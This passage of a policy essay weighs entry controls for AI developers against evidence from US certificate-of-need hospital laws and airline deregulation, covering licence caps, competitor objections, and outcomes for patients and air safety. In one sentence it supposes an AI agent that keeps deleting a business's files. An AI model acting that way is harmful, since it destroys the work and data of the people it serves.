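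Conduct rules can protect established companies too. A grandfather clause, which exempts existing companies from a new rule, raises newcomers' costs relative to theirs, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their retrospective *Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An AI law that exempted models already on the market would have this effect even if it required no license.

### What protection does to the companies inside

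A company that fears no new rivals has less reason to improve. Young argues in *Occupational Licensing* that licensing has mainly restricted entry and reduced competition, which has limited consumers' choices and raised their costs.

Whether weaker competition also makes products less safe depends on what customers notice. A business will switch developers if an AI agent keeps deleting its files, so competition should improve that kind of safety. But it usually won't switch because a developer is slow to find out whether its model can help design a virus. For catastrophic risks, a cap therefore probably removes less of the competitive pressure to be safe than it would in an ordinary market. It could still keep out a newcomer with a safer way of building AI.

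More seriously, a regulator may hesitate to shut down one of very few suppliers. Hellmann and colleagues assume that the regulator always closes a failed bank. In practice, insolvent banks have sometimes stayed open and gambled on recovering, and governments have often paid for rescues.

A regulator's reluctance to revoke licences can cancel the benefit of protected profits. In the earlier example, limiting competition raised the value of the licence from $200 million to $1 billion. Suppose that, with so few companies left, the chance that a company would lose its licence for taking a shortcut fell from 5% to 0.5%. The expected loss would be $5 million, half the $10 million under competition. In this example, the cap strengthens deterrence only if the chance of revocation stays above 1%.

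The shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 is some evidence that being one of a few suppliers doesn't guarantee protection from being shut down. But other companies' models remained available, and Fable soon returned. A regulator with only two licensed developers would have a harder decision about shutting one down if it supplied hospitals and the armed forces.

Smaller penalties help deter shortcuts because they are more credible than revocation. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw lists modifying, suspending and revoking licences as the main disciplinary tools of professional boards. In the example, a one-year suspension would cost the company about $100 million, so a 50% chance of suspension would deter the same $50 million shortcut as a 5% chance of permanent closure.

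### Which arguments need a cap

Screening and prevention require only a fitness test. The arguments about valuable licences and racing depend on limiting the number of developers, either with a cap or with a licence fee high enough to discourage newcomers, which Hellmann and colleagues also consider. Supporters of hospital entry controls also rely on limiting numbers when they argue that operations should be concentrated in fewer places because surgeons get better with practice.

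| Argument | What it depends on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening keeps out unsafe companies | A fitness test that can identify them | Licensing raises prices but safety doesn't improve |
| Prevention works where liability fails | A fitness test, or conduct rules that the state enforces before any harm | Companies that couldn't pay for an accident take as much care as those that could |
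| Valuable licences make companies careful | A cap or high fee, and a regulator willing to revoke | Accidents don't increase when profits fall |
| Fewer racers take more precautions | A cap that covers the important competitors | Companies with a big lead cut as many corners as those in a close race |
| Companies use entry control for their own benefit | Political influence over the entry rules, most easily through a need test | Established companies gain neither higher prices nor fewer rivals |
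| Protected companies improve more slowly | A cap or a very expensive fitness test | Safety improves as fast without new rivals as with them |
| Regulators won't shut an essential supplier | Very few suppliers | Regulators revoke licences just as readily when there are few suppliers |

Most proposals for licensing AI developers contain no cap. Their supporters can still appeal to screening and prevention, but they can claim that the licence will slow a race or protect profits only if they expect the test to exclude many companies. In that case, they have to answer the objections to a cap.

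## Certificate-of-need laws: how they work and whom they protect

For about 60 years, American states have used certificates of need to limit the number of hospitals and clinics. If entry controls mainly serve established companies, existing hospitals should face fewer rivals, charge higher prices and earn larger profits. Research supports the first prediction fairly well but gives little support to the predictions about prices and profits.

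### From federal requirement to federal target

In the 1960s, insurers and the government generally repaid hospitals for whatever they spent. A hospital therefore risked little by adding beds it didn't need. Its doctors could fill them by recommending more treatment, which insured patients had little reason to refuse. Hospitals also competed by buying the latest equipment, a pattern economists called the medical arms race. By several measures, hospital expenses grew by 6% to 9% a year between 1965 and 1978, as Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) report in *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?*, a review of the research. Legislators hoped a need test would slow this spending.

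New York began restricting hospital construction in 1964. Ten years later Congress passed a law withholding federal money from states that had no certificate-of-need programme, and by the early 1980s only Louisiana had never set one up. The original reason for the laws weakened in 1983, when Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis, so spending more on a patient no longer brought in more money. Congress removed the incentive in 1986. Eleven states had ended their programmes by 1990, although some later brought them back.

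Thirty-five states and Washington, D.C., still have these laws, according to *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026) from HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff. Many have narrowed them. South Carolina repealed most of its requirements in 2023. Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 that will end them for most acute care hospitals in 2030. North Carolina's 2026 budget removes them for inpatient rehabilitation, but a bill for full repeal has been stuck in the state House since the Senate passed it in April 2025, according to Carolina Journal's *NC budget repeals CON for inpatient rehabilitation care*.

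The federal government pushed states to adopt certificate-of-need laws in 1974, but now pushes them to loosen those laws. It is distributing $50 billion for rural health care, gives states a higher score if they make this change, and can take money back from states that break their promises. HFMA counts 17 states that pledged changes, while Jones (2026), in *Trump Dangles Rural Health Dollars To Push States To Change Hospital Laws*, counts six.

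Opponents have had less success in court. Jay Singleton, an eye surgeon in North Carolina, argued that the state's law violated the right to earn a living and created illegal monopolies. Three trial judges unanimously rejected the claim in December 2025, as Carolina Public Press reported in *Judges reject arguments against NC Certificate of Need law*. Singleton has appealed, and in June 2026 the state's highest court declined to let the case bypass the appeals court, according to Carolina Journal's *New Bern eye surgeon cites three reasons to reverse CON dispute ruling*.

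### One application in Connecticut

Suppose a group of surgeons wants to open a $6 million outpatient surgery centre in Connecticut. The state rewrote its procedure in 2026, but the old one still largely governs applications filed before 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Pullman & Comley's *Connecticut CON Law Overhaul*. Under the old procedure, the surgeons must announce the project in a local newspaper three days in a row, post the notice on their own website and ask other local websites to post it. They must then file the application between 20 and 90 days after the last newspaper notice and pay an $8,000 fee, based on the scale in the Connecticut Office of Health Strategy's *Guidance for Applicants*.

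State officials then have 30 days to decide whether the application is complete. If they want more information, the surgeons have 60 days to supply it, and the officials have another 30 days to check the answers and can then ask for more. A 2023 amendment requires officials to make reasonable efforts to limit these requests, according to Counsel Stack's *Certificate of need application process* (2026), but it doesn't set a maximum number of rounds.

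Once the application is complete, officials have 90 days to decide and can take 60 more for good cause. The legislature's researchers count the 90 days from the end of a 30-day public comment period. Officials must hold a public hearing if three people request one in writing, or if one person does so for an organisation of at least five people. A rival clinic with five employees could therefore force a hearing. If officials hold a hearing, their decision is due 60 days after they close the hearing record.

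Even without a hearing, an application with one round of questions could take 230 days from the last newspaper notice (20 + 30 + 60 + 30 + 90), or about seven and a half months. The state can also hire an outside consultant and charge the surgeons for it. If they opened without a certificate, they could be fined up to $1,000 a day.

Connecticut rarely refuses certificate-of-need applications outright. Of the applications it received from 2021 through 2023, it had approved 26% and denied 6% by October 2024, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Certificate of Need* (2024). Applicants had withdrawn 9%, and 9% were still in progress. The remaining half ended in a settlement, usually with extra conditions or changes to the project. These figures exclude anyone who was put off applying by the time and expense.

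Application fees vary widely between states. Massachusetts charges 0.2% of a project's cost, with a minimum of $500, so a $1 billion hospital would pay $2 million. Connecticut's top fee is $10,000. Applicants often spend more on consultants than on the fee. A 2011 article about North Carolina, based on one firm's prices, reported that help with an application and a public hearing cost at least $27,000, and that appeals cost up to $300,000. These sums are small for a hospital chain but could be a heavy expense for a few doctors opening a clinic.

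### The competitor's veto

In most regulated states, existing providers can present evidence against a newcomer's application, a power critics call the competitor's veto. Courtemanche and Garuccio count 38 regulated states, including a few that restrict new facilities without a formal certificate programme, and only six bar this practice. The term exaggerates existing providers' power, because officials make the decision, but opposition can be costly to an applicant even when it fails.

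The most detailed figures come from Kentucky. Cavanaugh and Mitchell examined 262 applications from January 2019 to May 2023 for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against these laws. Among applications that needed a full review, officials denied 57% of those that someone opposed and 16% of the others. Decisions took an average of 10.2 months with opposition and 5.4 months without it.

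Opposition may not have caused the whole difference. A hospital has the most reason to oppose a project that threatens its business, and it may also target weak applications that it expects to defeat. Kentucky lets applicants challenge an opponent's right to take part, so the figures probably don't include many frivolous objections.

Existing providers also benefited from a faster procedure for some projects, such as moving a facility within its county. Applicants using it don't have to prove need, and competitors can't intervene. More than 60% of existing providers' applications qualified, and officials denied only about 4% of all applications in this category. Some of the advantage is unavoidable, since only a provider that already has a facility can move it.

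Denial rates can understate the effect of competitors' opposition. West Virginia denied only 4% of applications in the years Kimbrell and Schmidt studied, but applicants withdrew another 17% because competitors opposed them. Existing hospitals can also go to court if the regulator rules against them. In North Carolina, Mission Health challenged AdventHealth's plan for a rival 67-bed hospital until the state Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in December 2025, according to *North Carolina's CON controversy* (Becker's ASC).

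Connecticut's new procedure will limit late objections. Opponents will have to come forward within 20 days of the applicant's first public notice, which must appear at least 21 days before filing, so they will have to act before seeing the full application. According to the law firm Robinson Cole's *Everything Old is New Again* (2026), hearings will become standard, and an applicant can avoid one only if nobody has won the right to intervene. An applicant who skips the hearing also gives up the right to appeal. Existing providers will still be able to force a hearing, but they will have less chance to surprise an applicant during the review.

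### Lobbying over the laws

Hospitals have traditionally defended certificate laws, but they often object when a state tries to extend them to more of their own business. In 2026 the Healthcare Association of Hawaii warned that exempting some new facilities could duplicate services and lower quality. Maryland's hospital association opposed a bill that would have required certificates for mergers. It shared the sponsors' concerns about private equity investors, but objected that hospital systems would need approval even to lease office space. This pattern fits the view that hospitals want entry controls to apply mainly to other providers.

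Not every large hospital company wants certificate-of-need laws. Sam Hazen, who runs the hospital chain HCA Healthcare, told Congress in April that the laws limit competition and raise prices. HCA is established in many places, but it is a newcomer wherever it wants to expand. Its Tennessee subsidiary needed state permission to open a new hospital in Spring Hill and received that permission in 2024. Tennessee's hospitals disagreed about repealing the state's law, and their association stayed neutral, which probably made the repeal easier to pass.

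Disputes between particular providers can also shape legislation. Mississippi's governor vetoed a reform bill in 2025 over a provision connected to a legal fight between Oceans Healthcare and St. Dominic Hospital, according to SuperTalk. Legislators removed the provision and passed the bill again in 2026. The new law limits where the University of Mississippi Medical Center can open facilities without approval, as Our Tupelo reported in *Governor signs bill for hospital improvements*.

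Connecticut's hospital association at first objected to the 2026 overhaul, then took part in negotiations that reshaped it (Krechevsky, 2026, *CT revamps approval process for major healthcare investments, deals*). Hospitals have useful knowledge about such a law, so their involvement doesn't prove capture. Lobbying shows what hospitals want from legislators but is weaker evidence of whether officials favour them when deciding applications.

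### What established hospitals gained

The table gives Courtemanche and Garuccio's count of the research. The stronger designs compare states before and after a change in the law, or places on either side of a state border. Other studies compare states with and without certificate laws, so their results may reflect other differences between those states.

| Effect of certificate laws on | All studies | Studies with stronger designs |
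|---|---|---|
| Number of competing facilities or programmes | 16 find fewer, 4 no clear effect | 7 find fewer, 3 no clear effect |
| Surgeries per hospital | All 14 find more | All 5 find more |
| Beds and imaging machines per hospital | 8 of 10 find fewer | Little evidence |
| Prices | 8 studies, with split results | None |
| Hospital efficiency | 10 find it worse, 1 better, 6 no clear effect | All 3 find it worse |
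| Hospital profits | Most find them lower | Both find them lower |

The best evidence on entry concerns outpatient surgery centres, which doctors often own and which compete with hospitals for profitable operations. Stratmann and colleagues studied six states that stopped requiring certificates for these centres between 1991 and 2019. The number of centres per person rose by more than 40% overall and by more than 90% in rural areas. Evidence about hospitals is less convincing. States without certificate laws have more hospitals per person, but they tend to be more sparsely populated and so need more hospitals to keep travel times reasonable.

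With fewer rivals, each hospital performs more surgery, but it may be unable to expand to treat the extra patients cheaply. Mayo and MacFarland found that certificate rules reduced the number of beds even among Tennessee hospitals that operated continuously from 1980 to 1984, which suggests that the rules restrained existing hospitals as well as newcomers.

There is no good evidence that this protection raised hospitals' profits. After Pennsylvania repealed its law in 1996, profits at existing heart surgery hospitals fell but later rose above their earlier level. Courtemanche and Garuccio also found that hospitals' average operating margins in 2024 were 5.1% in states with certificate laws and 5.9% in states without them. That comparison is crude, since the two groups of states differ in many other ways.

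Mitchell (2025), in *Certificate-of-Need laws in healthcare*, judges the laws much more harshly. After reviewing 128 papers, Mitchell found overwhelming evidence that they do not achieve their purpose and concluded that, on balance, they raise spending and reduce access to care. The two reviews differ partly over which side has the burden of proof. A study that finds no effect counts against the laws if supporters must show that they work, but against repeal if opponents must show that repeal would help. Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that in an earlier tally by Mitchell, 51% of results suggested that repeal would improve matters and 49% did not.

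The Kentucky Hospital Association funded Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, which nonetheless found little sign of the financial benefits that hospitals might expect from certificate-of-need laws. Free-market groups have published much of the criticism of the laws, including an August 2026 Cato Institute report that covered almost 130 studies (Pifer Parduhn 2026, *New Cato report excoriates certificate of need laws*).

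### How far this fits the capture account

Certificate-of-need laws were meant to control hospitals' spending but came to protect hospitals from cheaper competitors, and this change in purpose fits the capture account best. In 1974 Congress wanted more patients to receive care outside hospitals, where it was often cheaper. The Mercatus Center later counted 26 states whose certificate laws restricted outpatient surgery centres, the kind of alternative Congress had hoped to encourage.

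Stigler's theory of regulation also predicts higher prices or profits. Hospitals may have gained less than it predicts because they have little control over what they charge. The government sets Medicare's prices, and private insurers negotiate theirs. Weak competition may also have let costs rise and use up the extra revenue. Good data on prices and profits are hard to find, so researchers may have missed some gains.

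AI developers set their own prices, and most proposed licences would let a licensed company serve more customers. The hospitals' modest gains are therefore weak evidence that established AI companies would gain little from keeping rivals out.

### Protecting hospitals that treat poor patients

Supporters now defend certificate laws mainly as a way to keep struggling hospitals open. American hospitals must treat emergencies whether or not the patient can pay, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, can pay less than the cost of care. Hospitals cover these losses with profitable work such as routine surgery on well-insured patients. An outpatient centre can take those patients and leave the hospital with the losses. John Lewin, an adviser to Hawaii's governor, made this argument in 2026 against exempting surgery centres from certificate laws.

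The first step in this argument has some support. Plotzke and Courtemanche found that surgery centres attract the most profitable patients, and Bian and Morrisey found that the centres reduce hospitals' outpatient surgery by 4.3%. It is much more doubtful that hospitals spend the protected revenue on poor patients. According to the Mercatus Center, Stratmann and Russ found no difference in uncompensated care between states with and without certificate laws. States can also support this care directly, and Mercatus counted 26 that reimbursed providers for at least part of it.

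We know very little about how certificate laws affect hospital closures. Stratmann and colleagues found no evidence that ending certificate rules for surgery centres made rural hospitals close, but their estimate was very imprecise. They could not rule out an increase as large as 137% of the average closure rate in the repeal states, which would more than double closures. An older study by D'Aunno and colleagues found that rural hospitals in states with certificate laws were less likely to turn into other kinds of health care provider. Ohio lost 14 hospitals with maternity programmes after repealing its law, but some might have closed anyway.

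Tennessee plans to require care for poor patients directly. When its certificate requirement for hospitals ends in 2030, a new licence will require hospitals to treat Medicaid patients and provide about as much charity care as similar hospitals. A new hospital will have to share the burden of this care but won't have to prove that the community needs it. An old rural hospital could still run short of money if a competitor takes its best-insured patients, and the state may then have to subsidise it.

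## Certificate-of-need laws: effects on patients

Supporters of certificate-of-need laws also argue that they save patients' lives. Surgical teams tend to do better at operations they perform often, and a state that limits the number of hospitals offering an operation gives each team more practice. If this effect were large, a state could save lives by turning away a competent newcomer that a fitness test would admit. Early comparisons of heart surgery gave the argument some support. Most of the better-designed studies since then have found no benefit or some harm.

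### The argument from practice

Certificate-of-need laws increase the number of operations per hospital, and some states wrote that goal into their rules, as Stratmann (2022) describes in *The Effects of Certificate-of-Need Laws on the Quality of Hospital Medical Services*. A South Carolina hospital that wanted to offer diagnostic catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart to examine it, had to project at least 500 procedures a year within three years. It also could not reduce any existing laboratory in the area to fewer than 500.

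It's harder to show that practice causes better results. Hospitals that often perform an operation tend to have lower death rates for it, but patients and their doctors also seek out good hospitals. If that explains the pattern, sending more patients to a mediocre hospital won't improve its results.

Concentration also has drawbacks. Some patients have to travel further, and hospitals with fewer rivals have less reason to improve. The loss of competition may matter most for older patients, because the government sets Medicare's prices and hospitals have to compete for Medicare patients on quality instead. Gaynor and Town, whose review Stratmann cites, found that competition improved quality in most studies of Medicare patients. Results varied much more where hospitals set their own prices.

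### Why comparing states misleads

A simple comparison of states with and without certificate laws is as unreliable for judging the laws' effects on patients' health as it is for judging their effects on hospital profits. In Stratmann's data, states with certificate laws had populations that were 12.6% Black on average, compared with 3.5% in other states, and average unemployment of 7.4%, compared with 6.2%. Race and unemployment are both linked to health in the United States, regardless of hospital rules. Researchers can adjust for the differences they can measure, but they probably can't measure all of them.

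Stratmann's results for dangerous blood clots after surgery depend on the method of comparison. Nationwide, hospitals in certificate states had more clots, 4.6 per 1,000 patients against 4.3 in other states. In markets that straddle a border between the two kinds of state, hospitals on the certificate side had fewer, 4.2 against 4.5. When Stratmann compared hospitals within each of these markets and adjusted for local conditions, there was no clear difference.

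Border comparisons help because people on either side of a state line tend to be alike. In Stratmann's border markets, the Black share of the population was almost the same on both sides, although household income was about $4,000 lower on the certificate side. But other state policies also change at the border, and patients and providers can cross it. Horwitz and Polsky found that unregulated border counties had 6.4 more MRI scanners per million people than the regulated counties across the line. Someone in a regulated county can drive across for a scan, so a border study may understate the law's effect on people who live farther from the border.

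Other studies compare the change in outcomes after a state repealed its law with the trend in states that kept theirs. This removes the effect of any difference between the states that stays the same over time. But few states have repealed comparable rules in the same period, and several of the best-known papers rely on Pennsylvania's repeal in 1996. Anything else that changed in Pennsylvania at about that time could look like an effect of the repeal. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that many of these papers predate the discovery that the usual statistical methods overstate certainty when only a few states change their laws.

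### Heart surgery

Researchers have mostly tested the practice argument on coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. The operation is risky enough for differences in death rates to show up, and many certificate laws covered it.

Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) studied Medicare patients in the 1990s and found that they were more likely to die after bypass surgery in states without certificate laws. Hospitals in those states also performed fewer of the operations, as the practice argument predicts. DiSesa and colleagues (2006) used a national database kept by the Society of Thoracic Surgeons and also found more operations per hospital in certificate states, but no relationship between the laws and deaths. This is a problem for the practice argument because the additional operations did not come with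 lower death rates.

Conover and Bailey (2020) combined several of these estimates in *Certificate of need laws: a systematic review and cost-effectiveness analysis*. They calculated 1.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations in certificate states for bypass patients of all ages. For Medicare patients, they calculated 7.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 in states with strict laws but 4.9 more in states with looser ones. If practice explained the lower death rates, looser laws should bring a smaller benefit, and it's hard to see why they would do harm. The estimates come partly from different papers, but the reversal suggests they reflect other differences between states.

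Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010) found that after Pennsylvania's repeal, more hospitals opened heart surgery programmes and each programme performed fewer bypass operations. Deaths fell, contrary to the practice argument, as operations shifted towards surgeons whose patients were less likely to die.

For example, suppose two surgeons perform 300 operations each, and 2% of one surgeon's patients die but 4% of the other's, for a total of 18 deaths. If a new programme allows the better surgeon to perform 400 operations while the other performs 200, the total falls to 16, even though the operations are spread over more hospitals. Limiting the number of hospitals that perform the surgery is therefore a clumsy way to give the best surgeons more work. Li and Dor, who studied the same repeal, also found that hospitals became better at matching patients to treatments, sending the sicker ones for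 bypass surgery and more of the others for a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open.

Ho and colleagues (2009) found that deaths also fell in several states that dropped their heart surgery rules. The result was no longer statistically significant after about five years, which Courtemanche and Garuccio attribute mostly to less precise estimates. Stratmann describes the same paper as finding no difference in deaths, so reviewers who count such papers can evidently classify the same one differently.

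### Heart attacks and deaths from all causes

A shortage of nearby hospitals may harm heart attack patients, who need help within hours, more than bypass patients, whose surgery is usually planned in advance. Kevin Chiu reasoned that certificate laws might harm patients by discouraging hospitals from investing. In a 2021 paper, whose abstract the Healthcare Economist blog reprints, Chiu compared counties along state borders and found that heart attack deaths were 6% to 10% higher three years after a state introduced its law.

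This is the largest harm that any of the main studies attributes to the laws, but most states introduced them by the early 1980s, and treatment has changed a great deal since then. In Stratmann's more recent border data, heart attack patients in certificate states were about 2% more likely to die within 30 days, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Stratmann counted only patients admitted to a hospital, which excludes people who died on the way.

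*The Relationship Between Certificate of Need Laws and Mortality* (Cantor, Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) uses county death records from 1979 to 2004 to compare states that repealed their laws with states that did not. Repeal had no effect on deaths from cardiovascular disease or on deaths overall. This does not necessarily contradict Chiu, because cardiovascular disease also includes strokes and other conditions that could hide a change in heart attack deaths. Cancer deaths fell briefly after repeal, mainly because fewer people died of lung cancer. Better access to treatment might explain this, but lung cancer death rates depend largely on earlier smoking habits, so repeal may not account for the whole fall.

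Bailey (2016), in *The Effect of Certificate of Need Laws on All-Cause Mortality*, analysed deaths in American counties from 1992 to 2011, measuring how many services each state's law covered rather than just whether the state had one. The estimates leaned towards more deaths under the laws, but the effect was not statistically significant.

These two results make it unlikely that certificate laws have a large effect on how long people live, but they are weak evidence about any particular operation. If the laws saved 1.1 lives per 1,000 bypass operations, and American surgeons performed 200,000 of them a year, they would save 220 lives a year. A change of that size in either direction would be too small to detect among the roughly 2.5 million American deaths each year towards the end of the period Bailey studied.

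Evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic is less favourable to the laws. Choudhury and colleagues found that states that relaxed them in the first months had fewer deaths from Covid and several other illnesses, including diabetes and pneumonia. But being able to add beds quickly matters more in an emergency than in a normal year, and the states are hard to compare because the pandemic reached them at different times.

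### Care in hospitals generally

Stratmann's study covers more kinds of hospital care than the heart surgery papers. It uses nine official quality measures for more than 900 hospitals between 2011 and 2015, in 39 markets that cross the border between a state with certificate laws and one without. In the most thorough comparison, hospitals in states with certificate laws did significantly worse on three measures and significantly better on none.

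| Measure | Average in the border markets | Difference in certificate states |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among surgical patients with serious treatable complications | 113 per 1,000 | 6.2 more per 1,000 |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission for pneumonia | 12.0% | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission for heart failure | 11.8% | 0.20 percentage points more |
| Heart attack deaths, three readmission rates, blood clots and patients' ratings | Varies | No clear difference |

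Some of the markets have many more hospitals on one side of the state line than on the other. One has 68 in Texas and two in Oklahoma, so a couple of unusual hospitals could distort the comparison there. But the three differences remained when Stratmann excluded the most uneven markets and, in a separate check, states with few certificate rules.

The results are less convincing evidence that the laws caused the deaths. The gap in deaths after surgical complications shrank from 10.5 per 1,000 in 2011 to 4.2 in 2015, although states hardly changed their certificate programmes in those years, so something else was probably affecting it. Stratmann also counts a state as regulated if it has any certificate law, even one that has little to do with the care in question. The study gives fairly good evidence that the laws don't raise the quality of hospital care, and weaker evidence that they lower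 it.

Polsky and colleagues used a similar method to study home health care, in which nurses and therapists visit patients at home. They found that certificate laws did not affect how many patients had to go back to hospital.

### A nursing home result that seems to be backwards

In *Certificate-Of-Need Regulation and Healthcare Service Quality*, Fayissa, Alsaif and colleagues (2020) compared more than 14,000 nursing homes in 48 states, using data from 2012 to 2014. They found that health survey scores were 18% to 24% lower in states with certificate-of-need laws, and took this to mean that the laws made care worse.

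Fayissa and colleagues, however, seem to have read the survey scale the wrong way round. Inspectors give a nursing home points for each failing they find, and more points for serious or widespread failings. CMS's *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2015), the guide from the federal agency that runs Medicare, states that a lower score means fewer deficiencies and better performance. Fayissa and colleagues appear to have used this same score, since they took their data from the same federal website and weighted the three years in the same proportions as the agency does.

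This would also explain why homes in certificate states had low survey scores but slightly better inspection ratings and fewer complaints. The agency calculates the ratings from the survey scores, so a low score and a good rating reflect the same result. Fayissa and colleagues suggested instead that captured regulators might be giving these homes generous ratings.

Even when read correctly, the scores are weak evidence for the laws. CMS acknowledges that inspections vary between states, and a state with lenient inspectors will have low scores. The star ratings don't allow a fair comparison between states either, because CMS grades homes on a curve within each state. The best 10% always get five stars and the worst 20% get one, even if every home in the state is poor.

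The findings on staff don't depend on the survey scale. For-profit homes in certificate states gave each resident about six more minutes a day with nursing assistants and two fewer with licensed practical nurses, who have more training, so it isn't obvious whether residents were better or worse off. The results of an older study by Zinn are less ambiguous. In states that had stopped all nursing home construction, homes had fewer registered nurses and physically restrained more of their residents.

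### Why the reviews disagree

Three recent reviews cover much of this research and reach different verdicts.

| Review | What it covers | Verdict on patients | How it treats findings of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conover and Bailey | 90 articles, from a search that ended in 2010 | Fewer deaths after heart surgery, but more among older patients in general | Averages them with the other estimates |
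| Mitchell | 128 papers with more than 450 tests | The laws undermine quality | As evidence that the laws fail to achieve their purpose |
| Courtemanche and Garuccio | Papers up to 2025, sorted by the strength of their methods | No effect or harm in care that only hospitals provide, and mostly benefits in other care | Lists them separately |

As with Mitchell's earlier tally, the conclusion can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Conover and Bailey found three studies in which the laws reduced deaths, five in which they had no effect and three in which they increased deaths. Eight of the 11 studies therefore found no reduction in deaths, but the same number found no increase.

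Simple counts also give every null result the same weight. A null result from a large, precise study is good evidence that a law does little, but a small study may have been too imprecise to detect an effect. Counts also treat papers as independent when they aren't. Courtemanche and Garuccio list nine papers in which the laws lowered the quality of hospital care, one in which they raised it and nine with no effect or mixed results. At least three of the nine unfavourable papers examine Pennsylvania's repeal, and Kolstad wrote or co-wrote two of those.

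Conover and Bailey's finding on older patients rests on a single 1988 paper. Shortell and Hughes examined patients with 16 conditions and found that deaths were 6% higher than expected in states with strict laws. Conover and Bailey gave the paper a weight of only 25% because it was old and had flaws, but they still used it to set the worst case in their calculation of the laws' costs and benefits.

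In that calculation, the laws' expected costs in 2008 exceeded their expected benefits by $302 million, or 8%, yet Conover and Bailey put the probability that the laws do more good than harm at 54%. Both can be true because the possible net losses are larger than the possible net gains. The estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily, since the true costs could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the benefits to more than three times the benefits.

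The reviewers' affiliations may also influence how they see the evidence. Mitchell has written about these laws for the Mercatus Center and the Institute for Justice, which both oppose them. Conover was at Duke University and Bailey at Providence College. Courtemanche and Garuccio, who work at the University of Kentucky, had funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association. But they published an earlier version, *How Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Affect Hospitals?* (2025), through the university's Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise, an unlikely place to defend entry controls. Their conclusions about hospital care are also unfavourable to the laws. Their conclusion about other kinds of care is more favourable and needs a closer look.

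### Outpatient care and screening for safety

Courtemanche and Garuccio found seven studies of care that patients can get outside hospitals, and they count five in favour of certificate laws. That count overstates the support for the laws. Two of the five, by Malik and colleagues and by Sridharan and colleagues, have overlapping authors and appear to report the same research on an operation that joins bones in the lower back. Their results were also mixed, with patients in certificate states having fewer problems with pain and fewer readmissions, but more blood clots, infections and kidney complications.

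Another of the five, by Horwitz and colleagues, found that patients in certificate states had fewer scans of the kind that rarely help. Avoiding these scans is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the clinics are safer. Only two studies clearly report better results for patients. Cancienne and colleagues found fewer infections and emergency visits after keyhole knee surgery, and Gaines and Cagle found better results on some measures of hospice care. Both studies compare states that have the laws with states that don't, so they have all the problems of that method.

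In the main study of a repeal, however, Averett and colleagues found that patients in Pennsylvania became less likely to die after a hip or knee replacement once the state ended its law.

Courtemanche and Garuccio suggest that any benefit outside hospitals may come from screening, as in Leland's account of licensing. Officials who review an application for a surgery centre can ask how it would get a patient to hospital in an emergency and reject it if the answer is poor. Some states also require applicants to show a record of safe care. Unsafe centres would then never open, while existing hospitals, facing fewer rivals, might let their standards slip. Both effects would fit the pattern Courtemanche and Garuccio see in the research.

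But screening is a small part of what most certificate officials do. Stratmann lists the eight factors that Virginia's health commissioner must consider, including residents' access to care, the use of existing facilities, competition and the project's finances. None directly concerns the competence of the applicant's staff. The state's detailed plan does set staffing levels for some services, but it also sets minimum numbers of patients, which have more to do with need.

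The better results may have other explanations. Surgeons in certificate states perform fewer keyhole operations on knees, so they may be choosing patients who are more likely to do well. More of the patients may also have their surgery in hospitals, where help is close if something goes wrong. The data can't separate these explanations, because none of the surgical studies looks only at patients in surgery centres. Deaths at these centres are also so rare that a study could easily miss the accidents that screening is supposed to prevent.

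If screening does explain the benefit, a state could keep that benefit without a need test by requiring every surgery centre to have an emergency transfer plan and qualified staff, inspecting each centre, and licensing all that pass. Rejecting a centre that meets the standard because the area already has enough would add nothing to the screening. Only the practice argument could justify the rejection on safety grounds, and it has little support even in heart surgery.

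Nobody seems to have compared states that examine applicants' safety records with states that ask only about need, so the hospital research doesn't show that such a fitness test would work for surgery centres or AI developers. That comparison would be the most direct test of the screening explanation.

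## Airline entry controls and air safety

The hospital laws mix questions about need and safety, but American aviation came to handle the two separately. One agency decided whether the country needed another airline, and a second checked that airlines flew safely. In 1978 Congress abolished the need test and kept the safety rules. If limiting entry had made flying safer, accidents should then have become more common, or at least declined more slowly.

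### The Board, the FAA and the 1978 reform

From 1938 a federal agency, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. In 1958 Congress made a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responsible for safety. The FAA sets rules for aircraft, crews and maintenance, and its inspectors check that airlines follow them.

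Airlines had asked for the entry controls partly on safety grounds. After a series of accidents in the mid-1930s, their trade association told Congress that unfair competition was endangering the public, according to *The Effects of Airline Deregulation on Airline Safety* (De Jager, 1993). An industry asking for protection from competitors fits Stigler's theory, but the airlines could still have been right about the danger.

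The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the Board's control over entry, routes and fares, and the Board closed in 1985. Other changes at about the same time make the effect of deregulation harder to isolate. The FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which mostly fly small planes on short routes, in 1978. The country lost many of its air traffic controllers after a strike in 1981. According to *Aviation Safety* (1987), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), the FAA also cut its inspection force by 250 between 1981 and 1983, while the number of airlines was growing fast. GAO found that the FAA put certifying new airlines ahead of inspecting existing ones. The shortage of controllers and inspectors should, if anything, have made deregulation look more dangerous than it was.

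### Whom the Board protected

The 1938 law gave certificates to airlines that already flew scheduled services. These became known as the trunk airlines because they flew the main routes. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* reports that 79 companies applied to join them between 1950 and the late 1970s, often offering lower fares, and that the Board rejected or failed to act on every application. By then, air travel had grown more than 240-fold since 1938. The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank that favours free markets, but its count of zero approvals leaves little room for interpretation. The Board did admit 86 other airlines, including local carriers for smaller towns.

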